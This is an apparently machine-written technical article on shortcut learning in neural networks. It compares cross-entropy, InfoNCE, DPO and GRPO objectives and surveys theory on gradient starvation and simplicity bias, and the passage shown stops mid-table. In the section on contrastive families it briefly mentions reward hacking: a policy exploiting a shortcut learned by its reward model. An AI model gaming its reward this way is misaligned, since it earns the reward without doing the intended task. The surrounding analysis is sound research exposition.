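# Shortcut learning in neural networks, and how contrastive and reinforcement learning objectives affect whether a model learns rules or shortcuts

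## What shortcuts are and what each training objective rewards

Shortcut learning is a common failure of neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on large sets of numbers that training adjusts to fit examples. A network learns a shortcut when it gets its training examples right by using a superficial property that happens to accompany the right answer, instead of the relation its designers wanted it to learn. It then does well on new data only as long as that property still accompanies the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many seemingly separate failures under this name, including image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. Animals also learn shortcuts. In one experiment the paper describes, rats seemed to tell the walls of a maze apart by colour, until the researchers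 found that the rats were smelling the paint.

Training lowers a single number, the loss, or raises one, the reward. It strengthens anything in the network that helps do this, whether or not the designers intended it. Common losses differ in what they compare and where the answers come from, and researchers disagree about whether some lead to shortcuts less often than others.

### Stars and moons

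Geirhos and colleagues showed the problem with a toy task in which a small network of three fully connected layers had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The trained network did very well on new pictures made the same way. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, its accuracy fell to chance.

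A *cue* is any property of the input that helps to predict the answer in training, so shape and position are both cues. The *rule* is the relation between input and answer that the task exists to teach and that still holds when surface details change: a star is a star because of its shape, wherever it sits. Answering by position is a *shortcut*, a way of answering that works on the training data but fails when a superficial cue stops going with the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues call the rule the "intended solution" and admit that what counts as intended depends on the observer. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a retelling by three of the same researchers, puts it more bluntly: position and shape are both valid solutions to the training task, so there is no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. (In practice networks do have preferences, usually for whichever cue is easier to learn.)

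Researchers usually test a trained network on held-out data, a random part of the dataset that they set aside before training. This test is *in-distribution*, meaning that its examples come from the same source in the same way as the training examples. In the case of stars and moons, the test cannot show whether a network recognizes shape, because position also predicts the label in the held-out pictures, however many there are. A network that uses shape and a network that uses position therefore give the same answers.

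A *conflict example* is one on which the rule and the shortcut give different answers, such as a star at the top left, so it can show which of the two a network uses. An *out-of-distribution* test, whose examples come from a different source or process than the training data, can show this only to the extent that it contains conflict examples, and their share affects how to interpret the score. If positions are random, about half the pictures are conflict examples, and a network that uses only position scores about 50 percent, as if it were guessing. On conflict examples alone, the same network would score close to zero, while a network that was guessing would still score about 50 percent.

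Passing such a test rules out only one shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their toy data allow a third solution, counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars. A network that counts pixels would pass a test with scrambled positions, and only a test with scrambled sizes would reveal the shortcut.

Shortcut learning is easy to confuse with overfitting and random error. A network that has memorised its training pictures fails on new ones, so an ordinary held-out test reveals the problem. Geirhos and colleagues call this overfitting and rank it one level below shortcut learning, which that test does not catch. Random errors are unrelated to any cue, so a network that gets one picture in twenty wrong through noise also gets about one in twenty conflict examples wrong. Shortcut errors are concentrated in the conflict examples, where the cue suggests the wrong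 answer, so anyone who knows the cue can predict them.

The literature does not always distinguish memorisation from shortcut learning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) defines memorisation as the capacity to produce near-exact copies of training examples, but it mostly measures failure after the task's conventions change. A model can fail this way without copying anything if it has learned one convention as though it were permanent, and "shortcut" is a better word for that.

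Two other tests are common in this field. A *counterfactual pair* is two inputs that differ in one fact, chosen either to change the correct answer or to keep it the same. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) uses such pairs for robot control, where a model can learn to act on the camera image and ignore the instruction. When the instruction changes and the image stays the same, the robot's action should change, so a model that repeats its action is ignoring the instruction. A *partial-input test* removes the part of the input that the rule needs. If the model's score stays high, it must be using something other than the rule.

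### One puzzle in several formats

With language models, the superficial cue is often the *input format*: the task's wording, symbols, modality (text or image) and required form of answer. A card game from Chu and colleagues shows how much the format can vary while the underlying task stays the same. The model receives four cards and must write a formula that uses each card's value exactly once and equals 24. For an ace (worth 1), a three, a king (worth 10) and a six, one solution is 3 × 10 − 6 × 1.

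The hand can be given as text, in a list of four symbols, or as a picture of four cards, which the model must also recognise. Using pictures, Chu and colleagues trained on black suits and tested on red ones. One could also rename the symbols, for instance by writing Z for the king and stating that Z is worth 10. None of these changes alters the right answer, so they should not affect a model that has learned the rule.

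Chu and colleagues' main variation keeps the letters on the face cards but changes their values: jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt states the convention each time. With the hand K, 6, 3, 1, the training answer 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 makes 24, but under the test convention 3 × 13 − 6 × 1 makes 33, so the model needs a different answer, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3. The hand under its two conventions is a counterfactual pair, and the second version is a conflict example for any model that has learned "K is 10" and ignores the stated convention. A model can therefore fail by changing its answer when only the surface has changed, or by keeping its answer when the facts have changed. The sample prompt that Chu and colleagues print for the 11-12-13 version still has a line that counts face cards as 10. This may be a mistake only in the printed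 example, but if the test prompts had the same line, some of the failures would reflect a contradictory instruction.

The form of the answer can also change. Chu and colleagues did not test a multiple-choice version, but one could ask which of (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3, 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 and (1 + 6) × 3 + 10 solves the hand. The model would then check formulas instead of finding one. New shortcuts also become possible. If only one option equaled 24, a model could choose it without using the cards, and a partial-input test that hid the cards would show this. Here the first two options both equal 24, so the correct choice depends on the stated value of the king.

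### Cross-entropy: reproducing a given answer

In the formulas that follow, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with adjustable numbers $\theta$ gives to that answer. A language model builds its answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and $y_t$ is the token in position $t$. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further to reproduce given answers. Its loss is the cross-entropy:

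$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts with their answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the given answer's token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Since the probabilities must add up to one, raising the probability of the given token lowers the total for the rest, so the loss compares one token with all the others. A classifier that distinguishes stars from moons trains on the same loss with a vocabulary of two.

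According to the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), the answers are typically written by a human expert and sometimes by a larger, well-trained model. The model in training writes none of the text, so even the earlier tokens in the sum, $y_{<t}$, come from the given answer.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, puts several training methods into one notation, in which supervised fine-tuning gives every token the same weight of 1. So in the card puzzle, the "10" that depends on reading the convention counts as much as the equals sign. If the demonstration reads 3 × 10 − 6 × 1, the model gets no credit for the probability it places on (3 × 10 − 6) × 1, an equally good formula. If K is worth 10 in every training prompt, a model that always writes 10 for K can reach as low a loss as one that looks up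 the value each time.

### InfoNCE: finding the matching item

A contrastive objective is a loss that falls when the model scores one item above others. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced the best-known one, InfoNCE, which trains encoders. An encoder $f$ turns an input into a list of numbers, called its representation, that other programs can use. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes the usual pipeline, which trains the encoder on unlabelled data and then fits a small prediction layer on top of it using the available labelled data.

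In the form that Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, analyse, the loss is

$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}}(f) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(x,x^{+})/\tau}}{e^{s(x,x^{+})/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{s(x,x_i^{-})/\tau}}\right]$$

The anchor is $x$, its match is $x^{+}$, and the $m$ mismatched items $x_i^{-}$ are the *negatives*. The score $s$ measures how closely two representations point in the same direction. The loss is also a cross-entropy, as van den Oord and colleagues note, for the task of picking the match from among the candidates. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in score affect the match's probability. If the match scores 0.8 and nine negatives score 0.2 each, the match gets a probability of 17 percent at a temperature of 1 and 98 percent at 0.1. Lowering the temperature also gives more weight in training to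 the negatives that most resemble the anchor.

Contrastive learning doesn't require anyone to write answers. For images, a matching pair is usually made by altering one picture twice at random, such as by cropping or recolouring it. The negatives are altered versions of other pictures, drawn independently. In the card example, the encoder would match a photograph of a hand with its text description, and the descriptions of other hands would be the negatives. If each photograph had its own background and the descriptions mentioned it, the encoder could find the match from the background alone and discard the card values. Robinson and colleagues use the term *feature suppression* for cases like this, where the representation keeps some predictive properties of the input and loses others. The choice of negatives is therefore part of the objective, because a cue that all the negatives share with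 the anchor (the input being matched) cannot help to tell them from the match.

### DPO: preferring one answer to another

Another group of contrastive losses starts from judgements about answers. A person, or sometimes a program, looks at two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. Write $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The older use of such pairs is to train a *reward model*, a network $r$ that gives each answer a score, with the loss

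$$L_{\text{R}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This uses the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. A second stage trains the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers that score highly.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The second stage normally maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible solution to that problem has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the total is one. Solving for the reward gives

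$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference, and the reward-model loss turns into a loss on the language model itself. This is *direct preference optimization* (DPO):

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w)-g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

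Here $g_\theta(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far the model's probability for an answer has moved from the reference model's. Minimizing the loss raises $g_\theta$ for the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Training starts from the reference model, where $g_\theta$ is 0 for both answers and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. The loss depends only on the difference between the two $g_\theta$ values, so it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable, provided that the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

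In Rafailov and colleagues' standard recipe, a supervised fine-tuned model samples both answers and people mark the better one before DPO begins. Researchers who reuse a public preference dataset may be training on answers that another model wrote. In both cases, the pairs stay fixed while the model changes. For the card puzzle, a pair might contain 3 × 10 − 6 × 1, which equals 24, as the chosen answer and (1 + 6) × 3 + 10, which equals 31, as the rejected one. The loss rewards any property that distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one. The formula's value is one such property, but so is starting with a multiplication if the chosen formulas in the data tend to do that.

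### The policy gradient: scoring the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning the model, now called a *policy*, writes the answers it learns from. Each sampled answer, or *rollout*, gets a reward, and *policy-gradient* methods make the better-rewarded ones more likely. At each step training lowers

$$L_{\text{PG}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

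while treating the samples and the numbers $A$ as fixed. $A$ is the *advantage*, the amount by which an answer's reward beats what one would expect for that prompt. Apart from $A$ and the source of $y$, this is the cross-entropy again. An answer with a positive advantage acts like a demonstration, and an answer with a negative advantage acts like a demonstration of what to avoid.

The reward can come from a learned reward model or from a program that checks the answer. Chu and colleagues' checker gives 5 points for a valid formula that makes 24, −1 for a valid formula that doesn't, and as low as −3 for a malformed one. These scores don't depend on how the model found the formula, but the picture version also subtracts 1.5 points for misreading the cards, so its reward depends partly on an intermediate step.

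Methods differ in how they set the expectation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard choice, trains a second network of comparable size to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which drops that network, samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and grades them against each other:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

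Every token of answer $i$ gets this same advantage. If two of eight formulas are right, with rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the right ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If six are right, the right ones get +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives the general pattern that GRPO mostly reinforces successes on hard prompts and mostly suppresses failures on easy ones. If all eight answers are right, or all wrong, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

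The full GRPO objective, which training maximises, adds two brakes:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's probability under the current model with its probability under the model that sampled the answer, and clipping it keeps one batch from moving the model too far. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the distance from the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. Its formula divides by the length $|y_i|$ of each answer, so a token in a long answer counts for less. According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), common training packages now divide by the total length of the group, which gives every token the same weight. Two experiments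 described as "GRPO" may therefore have used different losses.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO compares answers to the same prompt and strengthens features that are more common in the successful answers than in the failed ones. It weakens features that are more common in the failures. GRPO does not identify which step caused the success. The comparison gives some protection against incidental habits, because a habit equally common in both groups is neither strengthened nor weakened on average. It gives no such protection against a shortcut that earns the reward, such as writing 10 for K when K is 10 in every training hand.

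*Rejection sampling fine-tuning* falls between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It samples answers from a model, discards the wrong ones and runs supervised fine-tuning on the rest. This reinforces all the habits in the correct answers, with no wrong answers to counteract them. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of the method on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, one using samples from the starting model and the other using samples from the current model. Both used the same loss, but the second pulled clearly ahead on two benchmarks later in training. Benchmark accuracy does not measure shortcut use, but the result is a reason for caution when comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, because those comparisons usually change both the loss and the source of the answers.

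### Two families called contrastive

InfoNCE is a *representation loss*, while DPO and the pairwise reward model's loss are *preference losses*. The two kinds are algebraically similar. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) builds an InfoNCE-type loss over any number of scored answers and shows that it becomes exactly DPO when there are two answers and all the weight is on the better one.

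However, representation and preference losses apply the formula to quite different data. A representation loss scores the similarity of two inputs, usually against many randomly chosen negatives, and trains an encoder. A preference loss scores answers to a single prompt, usually against one rejected answer from a similar source, and trains a model that writes or grades answers. A cue that distinguishes a photograph from a thousand random ones may not distinguish a good answer from a slightly worse one. Robinson and colleagues proved that InfoNCE can be fully optimised while a feature is lost, but their proof lets the number of negatives go to infinity, whereas DPO uses only one. Preference training may well lose features in a similar way, but showing this requires evidence from preference training itself.

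GRPO blurs the line between contrastive and reinforcement learning a little further. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites it, for right-or-wrong rewards, as a contrast over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in the group. But GRPO is not equivalent to DPO. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) proves this with an example in which two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 get advantages 2.0 apart when they are the only answers in the group, but only about 0.9 apart when two worse answers are added. In DPO, other answers don't affect how strongly a pair counts. A single system can also combine the two approaches, because the reward in policy-gradient training often comes from a pairwise reward model. If that model has learned a shortcut, the policy can learn to exploit it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this reward hacking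 and list it among the main limitations of PPO.

| Loss | Training input | What it compares | Who produces the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (supervised fine-tuning) | A prompt and one given answer | The given next token with all other tokens | Human experts or a stronger model |
| InfoNCE | An anchor, its match and many negatives | The match with the negatives, by similarity to the anchor | Nobody; the pairs come from the data |
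| DPO | A prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one | The chosen answer with the rejected one, relative to a reference model | Usually an earlier version of the model, before training starts |
| Policy gradient (GRPO) | A prompt and a reward for each sampled answer | Each answer's reward with the average for its group | The model itself, during training |

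## Mathematical accounts of why training settles on easy cues

The path that training takes largely determines which of several cues a network ends up using. Nearly all networks learn by *gradient descent*. At each step, the training program calculates how a small change to each weight (an adjustable number in the network) would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The network comes to rely first on cues that lower the loss quickly, which changes how much the other cues can still contribute.

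Researchers have proved theorems about this process, mostly for networks with one hidden layer or none. The conclusions depend heavily on how often the shortcut fails and how hard the rule is to compute.

### Two cues in a logistic regression

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier that trains on cross-entropy. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the inputs are a rule cue and a shortcut cue. The rule cue always equals $y$. The shortcut cue equals $3y$ in 95 percent of examples and $-3y$ in the other 5 percent, the conflict examples.

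Call the two weights $w_r$ and $w_s$. The *margin* of an example is $y$ times the classifier's total. It is positive when the answer is right and large when the classifier is also confident. Ordinary examples have the margin $m_o = w_r + 3w_s$, and conflict examples have $m_c = w_r - 3w_s$. An example with margin $m$ has the loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and pushes on the weights with a strength of $\sigma(-m)$, which is close to 1 for a confident mistake and close to 0 for a confident success. The average pushes on the two weights are

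$$g_r = 0.95\,\sigma(-m_o) + 0.05\,\sigma(-m_c), \qquad g_s = 3\,\big[0.95\,\sigma(-m_o) - 0.05\,\sigma(-m_c)\big]$$

At zero weights every $\sigma$ is 0.5, so the rule gets a push of 0.5 and the shortcut gets 1.35. The shortcut is less reliable, but it gets the larger push because it is three times as large. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the shortcut dominates in linear models of this kind if its size, multiplied by $2\alpha - 1$, exceeds the size of the rule cue, where $\alpha$ is the share of examples on which the shortcut is right. The condition holds here, since 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 is greater than 1.

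With a learning rate of 1, the weights after one step are 0.5 and 1.35. The classifier now gets ordinary examples right with a margin of 4.55 and conflict examples wrong with a margin of −3.55. The table gives the pushes at the first two steps and what happens if the shortcut is always right, with no conflict examples.

| Push | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 1, no conflict examples | Step 2, no conflict examples |
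|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the rule, from ordinary examples | 0.475 | 0.010 | 0.500 | 0.007 |
| On the rule, from conflict examples | 0.025 | 0.049 | – | – |
| On the rule, total | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.500 | 0.007 |
| On the shortcut, total | 1.350 | −0.116 | 1.500 | 0.020 |

At the second step, the conflict examples, which make up 5 percent of the data, supply 83 percent of the push towards the rule. They also make the push on the shortcut negative. If training continues this way, the classifier starts to classify conflict examples correctly after about 23 steps.

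This never happens without conflict examples. The gradient on the shortcut's weight is always three times the gradient on the rule's weight, so the shortcut's weight stays three times as large. The shortcut cue is also three times as large as the rule cue, so it supplies nine tenths of the classifier's output. The classifier would get every conflict example wrong however long it trained.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that larger networks benefit from the same effect. Once the shortcut can no longer reduce the loss on ordinary examples, the rare conflict examples make up a larger share of the gradient. In capable models, this can be enough to overcome the preference for the easy cue.

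### Gradient starvation

What happens to the rule in the version without conflict examples is a case of *gradient starvation*, a term from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. Once a network classifies its examples confidently with one cue, those examples produce almost no gradient, so the network learns little else from them. In the example above, the second push on the rule is 0.007, less than a fiftieth of the 0.38 it would be without the shortcut cue, even though the rule cue is the same.

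The 2018 paper studied frequent features that starve rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition. They assign each feature $i$ a strength $s_i$, calculated from the training data and the untrained network, and write $z_j^*$ for how strongly the fully trained network responds to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

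in other words, if making $i$ stronger leaves the network responding less to $j$. They prove that this happens between two slightly overlapping features of unequal strength when a network trains on a two-class task with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights.

The proof assumes the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) regime, in which a network is so wide that its internal features hardly change during training. Such a network behaves like a linear model on a huge set of fixed features, so the logistic regression is a reasonable small-scale example of it.

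Pezeshki and colleagues also showed the effect in a small, ordinary network. They trained it to separate two curved groups of points, which required using both horizontal and vertical position. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network ignored vertical position almost entirely. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore its use of vertical position, but replacing the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs did. The output penalty keeps the network from becoming so confident that the gradient disappears. They point out that starvation can also be useful, because ignoring the weaker cues prevents overfitting if the dominant cue still holds at test time.

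### Why conflict examples may not be enough

In the worked example, a few conflict examples were enough to make the model follow the rule over the shortcut. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) study the same kind of data, with a perfect rule cue and an imperfect shortcut cue, and find that the model still uses the shortcut to some extent.

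Given unlimited time, gradient descent on this loss approaches the *max-margin* classifier, the one that gives every training example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. For the two-cue data, that classifier has a rule weight of 1 and a shortcut weight of 0. But Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the shortcut's contribution, relative to the rule's, shrinks only as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, and more slowly the more reliable the shortcut is.

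In the worked example, the shortcut's weight stops falling at about 0.49, where the many weak pushes from ordinary examples balance the few stronger ones from conflict examples. After that, the shortcut's share falls only because the rule's weight keeps growing, which it does logarithmically. The rule needs more than five million steps to contribute ten times as much as the shortcut. The classifier gets all its training examples right long before then, but it would still fail on a test where the shortcut cue was much larger than in training.

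Nagarajan and colleagues tested this in neural networks by copying the ordinary examples in a balanced dataset until they outnumbered the conflict examples ten to one. The copies added no information about either cue, but the networks still became more sensitive to changes in the shortcut.

Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a second problem, which remains even if training runs forever. In real data, the rule cue takes many forms rather than being a single number. Digits, for instance, come in many handwritings, and they found that a classifier needs larger weights to fit more of them. The classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the many ordinary examples and a small correction for the few conflict examples, so even the max-margin solution includes the shortcut.

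Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that a model can correct a shortcut's errors on the training data without using the rule. Their data have a rule cue of size 1 that is always right, a shortcut cue of size 10 that is right 90 percent of the time, and 298 noise inputs. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly. It scored below 40 percent on a test that reversed the shortcut's relation to the label, although a model that used only the rule cue would have been perfect on both sets.

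The gap arises because each training example has its own random noise. The model can memorise the hundred or so conflict examples by their noise and use the shortcut for the rest. Once it gets the conflict examples right during training, training on them no longer moves it towards the rule. New conflict examples have new noise, and the model got only about 30 percent of them right.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the rule when conflict examples are few enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise inputs. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than there are training examples, so the problem is not limited to oversized networks. They attribute it to cross-entropy, which keeps falling as margins grow, even if the margins are very unequal. In the same setting, with fewer inputs than examples, a classifier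 with equal margins on all training examples must use the rule alone. They therefore designed losses that rise again once a margin passes a threshold, and these reduced shortcut use in several image and text tasks. The argument for equal margins assumes that the rule cue determines the label perfectly, which is reasonable for recognising a bird but less so for predicting an illness.

Penalising large weights, the usual defence against memorisation, can make a model rely more on shortcuts. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove for linear regression that the penalty with the best in-distribution test score lies in a range where strengthening the penalty increases reliance on the spurious cue. Choosing the penalty by that score, as is usual, therefore produces a model that relies on the cue more than it would under a weaker penalty.

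### Rules that are harder to compute than the shortcut

In all these examples, a single weight is enough to express either the rule or the shortcut, but most rules that people want a network to learn are more complicated. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple functions. Researchers used to mention it mainly to explain why networks generalise well, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it also explains their failures.

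Shah and colleagues measure a cue's simplicity by the number of straight cuts a classifier needs to separate the classes using that cue. If all positive examples have high values and all negative ones have low values, one cut is enough. If the classes alternate in bands along the scale, the classifier needs a cut between each pair of neighbouring bands. They prove that when a network with one hidden layer is given a one-cut cue and a three-band cue, both of which predict the label perfectly, it learns to rely on the one-cut cue and barely changes its weights on the other.

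Shah and colleagues trained networks on one simple cue that was 95 percent accurate and many seven-band cues that were each 100 percent accurate. The networks scored about 95 percent, and scrambling all the seven-band cues did not change that score, so they were relying only on the simple cue. Without the simple cue, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100 percent, which shows that the easier cue had kept them from learning the better ones. Averaging the answers of several trained networks did not help, because each had learned the same shortcut.

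Shah and colleagues' proof holds the output weights fixed and covers a few steps of training. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyze a whole training run of a network with one hidden layer. Both layers learn, and the analysis does not use the NTK assumption that features stay fixed. The rule in their task is whether two inputs are equal, so neither input predicts the label alone. The shortcut is a third input that usually matches the label.

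The shortcut and rule features both grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut has a head start that increases with the number of inputs. Once the network gets most examples right by a wide margin, learning slows and the shortcut suppresses the rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, if conflict examples are rare enough, accuracy tends to 100 percent on ordinary examples and to zero on conflict examples, even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn the rule without the shortcut.

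When the share of conflict examples stays constant as the number of inputs grows, the shortcut in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations instead overshoots, as in the logistic regression, and then shrinks enough for some neurons to learn the rule. The shortcut remains in a separate group of neurons. They prove the overtaking only for a simplified single neuron, and there is still no proof for the whole network.

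### Predictivity and availability

"Simple" is hard to define outside such constructed data. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the literature uses several non-equivalent notions of simplicity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader idea that separates a cue's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the training label, from its *availability*, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In the logistic regression, the shortcut has a predictivity of 95 percent and gets its availability from its size. In a photograph, a large background is more available than a small bird in front of it.

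One experiment used generated data with two noisy cues, varied how often a cue was right separately from how available it was, and compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. When both cues were right 90 percent of the time, networks preferred the more available one. If a cue's advantage in availability was large enough, they preferred it even when it was right only 85 percent of the time. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the more available cue.

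Hermann and colleagues support this with an analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer. Each cue $i$ has an availability $a_i$ and an average value $\mu_i$, which rises with the cue's predictivity. A network with ReLU activation is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$. This resembles the condition for the first step of the logistic regression, which multiplied a cue's size by its reliability. The result relies on an approximation of the network's kernel and assumes that the cues vary little within each class.

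They also prove that linear networks have no availability bias. This seems to contradict the worked example, since logistic regression is linear, but the result depends on how they measure bias. They measure how the shape of the learned function changes when one cue grows. Under their assumptions, a linear network can learn only one shape, so the measure is zero whatever the sizes of the cues, even if the two cues contribute unequally. Their experiments, where linear models came close to the best classifier, are better evidence that such models can correct for a cue's size when doing so fits the data better.

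Predictivity and availability may also be harder to separate in practice than in theory. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained models and found that it rose when the shortcut became more predictive. The measure also missed shortcuts that the model learned after another one.

There is some dispute about where the bias comes from. Most of the accounts above attribute it to gradient descent. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes research that found a preference for simple functions in untrained networks with random weights, and attributed it to activation functions such as ReLU. Both explanations could be true, because gradient descent starts from such a network.

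Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression rather than modeling its mechanism. The learner minimizes the combined length of its hypothesis and a list of corrections to the hypothesis's errors. It therefore adopts a more complex rule only if the rule shortens the list by more than it lengthens the hypothesis. For example, a shortcut that is right 95 percent of the time leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty per label, so a perfect rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe gives a shorter total only after about 3,500 examples. If the shortcut is always right in training, there are no corrections to save, and the learner keeps the shortcut however much data it has. Kasetty and colleagues found that as the dataset grew, networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. The theory also implies that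 more data can do harm, because a larger dataset can favor a complex cue that is unreliable outside the training environment.

More data can also help by delaying memorisation. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained image generators on small black-and-white patterns in which every group of pixels had to obey an even-number rule. The models learned the rule in about 1,000 steps with groups of two pixels, 10,000 with groups of three and 100,000 with groups of four. The time until they began to copy training examples hardly depended on the rule and grew almost in proportion to the size of the dataset. With groups of six, models trained on up to 2,048 examples memorised them before they could learn the rule, while models trained on about 4,000 or more learned it. The task has no competing shortcut, but memorisation competes with learning the rule, much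 as it does in Puli and colleagues' data, where the model could fit the conflict examples by memorising their noise.

### Three strategies under a policy gradient

Policy-gradient training updates the model using its own answers, so it can strengthen a strategy only if the model sometimes uses that strategy. The model's initial behavior therefore matters more than it does under cross-entropy training.

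Suppose a language model answers a type of question with one of three strategies. It applies the rule with probability 0.1, uses a shortcut with probability 0.6 and fails with probability 0.3. The rule always earns a reward of 1, the shortcut earns 0.95 on average and failure earns 0. The model turns a score for each strategy, called a *logit*, into a probability by exponentiating the scores and rescaling them to add up to one. With a learning rate of 1, the expected policy-gradient update to logit $z_i$ is

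$$\Delta z_i = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$$

The mean reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.67. The rule beats it by 0.33 and the shortcut by 0.28, but the model uses the shortcut six times as often:

| Strategy | Probability | Reward | Change in logit | Reward, shortcut less profitable | Change in logit, shortcut less profitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.1 | 1 | +0.033 | 1 | +0.075 |
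| Shortcut | 0.6 | 0.95 | +0.168 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Failure | 0.3 | 0 | −0.201 | 0 | −0.075 |

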